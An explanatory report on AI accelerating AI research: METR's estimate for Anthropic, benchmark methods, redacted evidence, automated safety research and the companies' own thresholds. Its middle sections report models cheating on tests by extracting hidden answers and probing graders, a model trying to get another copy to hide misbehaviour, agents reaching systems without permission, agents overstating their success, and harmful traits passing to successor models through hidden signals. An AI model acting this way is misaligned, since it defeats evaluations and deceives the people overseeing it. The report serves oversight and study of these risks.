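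Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. METR had reasons to expect a smaller speedup, since new improvements get harder to find and progress depends on compute. A large acceleration would therefore need a remarkable increase in something else.

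Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's view in June that Claude was much worse at choosing goals than at running experiments. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, it is therefore doing so with people still in charge of the research.

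### The index behind the estimate

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have sat different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D. In its usual form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

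where α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, this puts models and benchmarks on one scale even when some models have not taken every test.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks become useless. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 98%. Another ten points of capability add less than two percentage points, a gain that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, so the capability estimates for its newest models are less certain than those for older ones.

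Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The interval does not include the uncertainty from METR's choice of how to analyse the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, based on the public models alone,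 one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

### AI's share of the acceleration

METR looked at Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that growth in compute did not cause the faster pace. Compute was already growing during the earlier period, so it could explain the change only if it had started growing faster.

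That rules out one explanation, but several others remain, including more staff and better methods that people found without much help from AI. METR had data on headcount and on who made which advances. Its interviews and the staff surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. From this evidence, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called the number substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

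Even if METR is right that the pace of research doubled, AI's own contribution may be less than a doubling. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without the additional help from AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making today's research 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. With the same share, AI would be making research about 1.2 times as fast under METR's low figure of 1.3, and about 2.1 times as fast under its high figure of 3. These calculations leave out whatever help AI already gave during the earlier period.

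METR's finding about training compute also does not show how much the compute for experiments and for running models contributed. Anthropic has to run very many agents to get their help with research. The resulting progress still comes from AI, but it requires money and chips, and it may stall if the budget for agents stops growing. Extra compute can also raise a test score directly, by letting a model work longer on each question. METR received data on what the agents spent on the benchmark tasks, so it could look for this effect. Outsiders cannot do the same for models they have no access to.

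### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on the missing material, which they did. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

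Readers cannot work out whether 80% is a reasonable share for AI without the estimates of algorithmic progress. They also cannot judge METR's tentative finding on bottlenecks, a subject on which METR changed its mind several times as it received more data. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers debate both questions, though it might not settle them, because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

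Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker one to hide totals, which would tell a competitor little about how to achieve them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let somebody outside METR and Anthropic read it without giving it to competitors.

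METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also pointed out that companies may be less willing to give it access again if it criticises their redactions.

One planned check was for METR to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped it midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the company's figure of about 6% for safety still has no outside confirmation.

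### Whether the benchmarks exaggerate the speedup

The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own evidence of acceleration: progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but poor at judgement. An AI model could improve twice as fast at programming problems while its research judgement improved at the old rate. METR accepts that the index has this limitation, but also saw signs that it has at times understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

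Another objection is that the earlier period was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The public numbers give the objection only modest support, because Anthropic's earlier pace looks normal for the industry. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put the company's trend, up to Opus 4.6, at about 13.6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best models from all companies have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index uses a different set of benchmarks and its trend includes a few months after October 2025.

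If Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, it should now be gaining about 26 points a year, but Epoch describes the public frontier as advancing at a constant rate. Both could be true if the acceleration is mainly in unreleased models. A company can also speed up while catching up with a competitor, without advancing the frontier.

METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR offers two explanations. One is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, in which case 1.9 may overstate the change. The other is that competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so their scores may be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. At 1.4, a year of research yields less than 17 months of progress at the earlier pace, compared with almost 23 months at 1.9.

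### Staff estimates and the developer trial

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the benchmark trend suggests. In October, informal polls on the workplace chat program Slack gave an average productivity gain of about 12 times for people using the best internal model. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The various figures measure very different things:

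| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff guesses of their productivity with and without AI, October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code per engineer in spring 2026 and before coding agents |
| 4 times | Staff guesses of their output with and without Mythos Preview, March 2026 |
| 1.9 times | Anthropic's progress on benchmarks after and before October 2025 |

METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the whole company. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and thinks the true gain from Mythos Preview was somewhat below fourfold.

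Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a fourfold productivity gain would mean. On one straightforward interpretation, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all its AI assistance if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may be thinking only of the programming tasks that AI does best, or of work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

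When AI speeds up engineering, overall AI progress speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier and more sceptical essay, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If algorithms account for 70%, the essay's estimate means that they were improving about 21% to 29% faster.

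The twelvefold claim and METR's doubling could both be roughly right, because adding researchers without adding chips has diminishing returns. In the growth model, if λ is 0.6 and researchers and experiments are equally important (a σ of 1), twelve times as many researchers on the same chips speed up software progress by a factor of only 2.1. The polls may still be unreliable, but a huge gain in individual productivity would not by itself refute METR's much lower figure.

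Thomas Kwa of METR used the code figures to estimate how much more productive researchers have become. If engineers spend half their time writing code and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, then even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could finish only twice as many projects and produce only twice as much code. Code output has risen eightfold, so the amount of other work per project cannot be fixed, and Kwa argues that researchers have plausibly become more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, because the extra code may come from testing many more ideas without finding good ones any more often, and some of it may be waste.

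The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports is a trial that METR ran in 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

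This result is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do seem to speed programmers up, but that its trial method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others did not submit the tasks where it would help most. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A trial without such tasks mainly measures work where AI makes little difference, so the true speedup was probably larger than the data showed.

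The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but the error it found in their estimates is too small to account for the gains reported in the Slack polls. A task that would have taken ten hours without AI felt like about eight with it but took about twelve, so the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. With the same error, a claimed 12-fold gain would be a real gain of 8-fold. People's estimates could be further off now, since someone who has not worked without AI for months has little to compare with. But the gap between the polls and the benchmark trend is probably due more to the difference between speeding up one person's tasks and speeding up the company's progress.

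### How the official assessment moved

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based much of its case about automated research on self-reports from a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that these claims covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Mythos Preview.

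Mythos Preview made the trend harder to read. It scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, or roughly five months of progress at the old rate. But Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the line, within the margin of error. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough to explain Mythos. He noted that staff had reported a twofold gain from Opus 4.6 in February and a fourfold gain from Mythos soon afterwards, and found the rate of increase more believable than the absolute numbers.

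In August Anthropic published a new risk report covering its models up to 15 July. The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate.

Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it made an estimate close to two seem clearly below it.

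Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose. That credit is fair, and the disclosures also allowed METR to find the problem.

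The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of at least 1.5. The Haiku 5.5 card then estimated 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9 in November. The estimates have risen as the data have improved. But much of the rise came from adding newer models to the same calculation, and the first figure was a lower bound, so the increase does not mean that research got a quarter faster in about six weeks.

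In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the work. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Anthropic has previously reported less acceleration than METR thought likely, so the analysis would be most useful if it included some of the evidence Anthropic redacted.

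### OpenAI's automated research intern

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's main claim, made in September, is that it has built its automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based the claim on its own measurements.

The word "intern" fits because the system often needed help. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's later estimate for October, that agents completed 35% of such tasks without help, is a stricter measure because it excludes successes that needed intervention.

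The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that any of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's November figures are evidence against a completely flat trend, because unaided success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But the choice of tasks may explain part of that rise, so results on tasks of constant difficulty could still be flat. Testing each new model on the same set of real research tasks would help to settle this.

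Success rates are also weak evidence of the pace of research unless OpenAI reveals what share of the work such tasks make up. If they make up 40% of a project, and agents complete 35% of them without taking any of a researcher's time, the agents remove 14% of the work and the project runs about 1.16 times as fast. The gain could be higher, because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish, or lower if people spend the saved time checking results. Outsiders could measure OpenAI's acceleration as METR measured Anthropic's only if OpenAI let them see its compute records and its unreleased models' scores.

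OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its March 2028 target, according to the Indian Express. The target is an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI pursue what its developers and users intend. Unlike an intern, who can work on questions chosen by others, this researcher would have to choose good questions itself. OpenAI's agents have made the least visible progress on that part of research, and the company has about 16 months from its November figures to automate it.

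## Errors, reward hacking and human review in automated research

An automated research loop can go wrong even when its agents are good at their work. It may count lucky results as improvements, reward agents for cheating, or pass one model's faults on to the next. People could catch many of these problems, but agents already produce more work than people can check carefully.

### False discoveries

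Suppose agents test 5,000 changes, and 1% of them are real improvements. The test passes 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the other changes. This means 40 of the 50 real improvements pass, along with about 248 of the 4,950 changes that do not help. Only about one in seven of the changes that pass is a real improvement.

Testing the survivors again on fresh data removes most of the false ones:

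| | Real improvements | False improvements | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first test | 40 | 248 | 14% |
| Pass a second test | 32 | 12 | 72% |
| Pass a third test | 26 | 1 | 98% |

The second test takes only 288 more runs, about 6% of the original number, but it discards 8 of the 40 real improvements. The third takes 44 runs and discards about 6 more. These repeats take little computing when a run lasts minutes, but a great deal when each one means training a large model. Each repeat also needs test questions that played no part in earlier decisions, and these can be scarce. A change that passed because it happened to suit certain questions will pass again on the same ones.

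Self-improving systems usually reuse the same test examples many times. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads them to accept changes that bring no real gain. For 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. The researchers then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that the search had never used. When the search reused 2,000 test examples, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real gain. Picking the best of eight changes favours those that score well by chance, and repeating this for 200 rounds gives more chances to accept one. Later changes also adapt to the quirks of the reused examples. Fresh data in every round would remove only this last cause.

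Sun and colleagues' remedy gives the search only the accepted change, if any, and withholds the scores. It also requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. It accepted no false changes, but it can miss small improvements. Suppose the old and new programs get different results on a tenth of the 2,000 examples, and the researchers allow a 5% chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. By the paper's formula, the first round can reliably detect an improvement of about 2.7 percentage points. By round 200, after three accepted changes, the improvement must be about 6.3 points to be detected as reliably. With five times as many examples, 2.8 points would be enough.

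However, the false changes did little harm to the final program. Accepting the best-scoring change in each round improved accuracy by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for the stricter method. False discoveries matter more when other researchers build on them one at a time.

Agents may also exploit a reused test less than theory suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a 32-token description of the winning method. The fresh agent largely matched the original result, so most of the gain could not have come from quirks of the test examples. In another trial, they gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data, and fresh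 agents could not reproduce those advantages. Asking another agent to repeat a result from a short description is therefore a useful check.

A good result can also come from a lucky program instead of a good idea. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents write many programs for the same ideas. In one setup, the programs with the best early scores beat the baseline by 0.80 percentage points on average on new data, but newly written programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.35. A few tasks account for most of the difference. Still, a laboratory takes less risk by reusing a winning program than by basing further research on the idea behind it.

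### Reward hacking

If an agent has found a way to cheat on a test, repeating the test does not expose the cheating, because the same method will usually work again. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, for example, an agent that had disabled the check on its honesty would have got a perfect score every time. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), automated research is especially prone to such cheating because agents have many possible actions, broad permissions on the computers they use, and a goal that is hard to specify exactly.

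In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

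| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The middle estimate is therefore very uncertain, with an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some tasks legitimately without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success certainly overestimates it. METR considers none of the three figures robust, though other evidence led it to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

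Even with people looking for cheating, METR could not narrow the estimate to within a factor of 20. A research loop that uses only the score would count every undetected cheat as a success, and would keep changes that made cheating easier along with those that made the agent better at its work.

METR took some reassurance from how easy the model's misbehaviour was to see, because OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. By the same reasoning, a later model that appeared to cheat much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

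Choosing agents by their scores does not always make them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a series of agents that rewrote their own software, and tested them on writing faster code for graphics chips, a task that had not been used to select them. The first agent cheated in 55% of cases, a later one in 39% and the last in 32%, while an agent designed by people cheated in 39%. The paper could not identify which changes caused the decline, and a third of cases is still far too many for an unsupervised system. Cheating can also have effects outside a test. In 2026, agents being tested at more than one company reached external systems that they had no permission to enter.

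### Faults that pass from one model to the next

A model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults in fairly obvious ways. If it writes training examples that flatter the user, the next model will learn to flatter. If it writes a scoring program with a bug, the next model will learn whatever the bug rewards. A careful person could find either fault by reading the examples or the code.

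In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a form of inheritance that is much harder to see. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, came to prefer owls too after being trained on those numbers. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can also pass from teacher to student this way. Removing every open reference to the trait from the data does not prevent this, so a person reading the data would find nothing to object to.

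The cause is still unclear, but the effect appears mainly when teacher and student start as the same model. A plausible explanation is that the two models store number patterns and preferences in the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers would also make its other habits more like the teacher's. According to Nature Asia, the study mostly used simple traits, such as a favourite animal or tree.

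Later work found the same effect with more serious traits. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model with a tendency to hack. The students then tried to hack in 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later generations. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores an AI judge gives a student's answers, but it detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

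Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning is a general property of language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the effect but found that its strength varies with the trait, the task and the model, and that one model, Ministral, did not show it at all.

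Hidden traits are more likely to pass from a model to its successor if an AI company retrains the same model than if it trains the successor from scratch with new weights. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions a study in which ordinary text carried a trait between different architectures. Filtering the training data is not enough in either case. The company also has to test the new model for the old one's faults, but it can test only for faults it knows about. If it finds a fault late, it may have to train the model again.

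### More code than people can check

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review, rose from 21 to 44 a month per active developer. The company's total more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

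| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with a written comment from a human rose by about two-thirds, but the total more than tripled, so the number without one roughly quadrupled.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and that one company with an unlimited AI budget may not be typical. The company makes customer-support software, where a serious fault soon leads to complaints. A fault in the code that trains an AI model could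 be harder to notice, because the model might still work well and behave differently only in rare situations.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher said that his colleagues had little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another had produced.

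AI reviewers can work as fast as AI authors, but they are not yet good enough to replace people. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes studies in which automated reviewers gave inflated scores to papers written by language models and marked papers down for mentioning risks. It also cites an agent that claimed success on all eight tasks, though checks confirmed none of them. *MLReplicate* (2026) concludes that automated review can filter out some bad work but cannot reliably judge whether research is scientifically valid. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same weakness in the outside reviewing tool their agents relied on.

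Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick some of a laboratory's experiments and code changes and question the people responsible, as in an oral exam. Researchers who could not explain their work without help from AI would have to stop building on it until they understood it. Checking a sample takes far less time than reading everything, and the prospect of an audit would give researchers a reason to pay attention. But an audit cannot find a fault that both the auditors and the researchers overlook. The proposal also does not require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully do that.

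### Automating safety research

If agents can speed up the work that makes AI more capable, they may also be able to speed up safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce each of ten known faults in language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with users who are wrong.

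Five agents worked on a fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then ran three to five tests and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each. It combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero, even if it closed 90% on the others. This made it harder to succeed by fixing only what one test measured. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

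For all ten faults, the top method also worked on a test that the agents did not know about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. This trial is closer to what a laboratory would need, because the model being corrected was more capable than the one correcting it. Sonnet's best attempt scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full safety training. But Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to choose its method, so the 65% may be too high.

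Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. It still shows that agents can cheaply try far more methods than people can. The agents cost about $4 an hour, whereas the human researchers received $150.

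The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, which amounts to deliberately making a false discovery. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued a higher score more aggressively might tamper with the tests.

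### Why alignment is harder to score

Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure. New or rare faults may have no test. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Confirming that a new training method has halved the rate would take many more. A gain in capability is usually easier to confirm, because it appears in ordinary use.

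A model can also score well on a safety test because it recognises the test, and then behave badly afterwards. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Recognising the test matters less when the test measures programming ability, because a model cannot solve a hard problem just by knowing that it is a test, unless it finds a way to cheat.

People cannot reliably judge the answers to some research questions, such as whether a model is hiding information or whether a supervision method will still work on models smarter than the method's designers. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automating such research could be dangerous because reviewers could miss an agent's mistakes. The laboratory might then release a model because of a faulty safety argument.

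Tests of alignment may also take longer. In the Anthropic study, five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each training run took half an hour. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on a project for two days, the same agents could test only five methods in that time, with each agent testing one at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A company could narrow the gap by running more safety tests in parallel, but it would have to hold back its capability work until the slowest tests finished.

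## Which rules cover automated AI research, and proposals to slow it

No law in California, New York or the European Union limits how fast AI may speed up AI research. The rules that address the subject most directly are ones AI companies wrote for themselves. The laws apply mainly to companies with very large models or revenues, so a company like Discovery Loop could automate much of its research before most of these laws applied to it.

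### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

The other, "dramatic acceleration", applies when Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in any earlier extended period without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, two years of progress would fit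 into one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic made this definition harder to meet during 2026. In April, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without AI, and required only a trend that "could lead to" greater acceleration. By July, Anthropic had added the comparison with its fastest earlier period and replaced "could" with "seems likely to". It made these changes while its own estimates of acceleration were approaching a factor of two.

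OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) each have two thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical.

| Company and threshold | What crosses it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace its research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | More security work, logging, alignment tests and outside review |
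| OpenAI, High | Models help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Using AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security that can resist criminal groups and insiders |
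| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security that can resist most attacks by leading states |

A laboratory progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, METR's estimate for Anthropic, would be just short of Anthropic's threshold for acceleration. It would arguably exceed Google DeepMind's lower threshold, which includes no number, but it would be far below the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's response at that threshold is the strictest of the three, but a laboratory could change a great deal before triggering it. OpenAI's "research intern" sounds much closer to the High threshold than the Critical one.

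*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The policy's plan for this stage includes ambitious security research and "eyes on everything", a state in which Anthropic logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats from employees and AI systems. At least one independent expert must also review Anthropic's published progress on these measures. Anthropic has already completed one of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and had compared the system with the outsiders who search for such flaws for rewards.

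Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither a state-backed attacker nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that its AI systems have manipulated the evidence for their own safety. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

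### How Anthropic loosened its promise to pause

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model only if its capabilities were well below the next threshold or Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. If neither condition was met, Anthropic had to hold the model back whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The new policy promises a delay in only two situations:

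- Anthropic has a model over the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

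Neither condition is easy to meet. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated researcher, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor is close. The second condition requires evidence about every competitor's safeguards, and one careless company would release Anthropic from the promise. The commitment is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

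Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can now release a finished model without passing any required check. Anthropic has to make a good argument for safety, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. This is mostly right, with one exception. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the company justifies a decision largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose.

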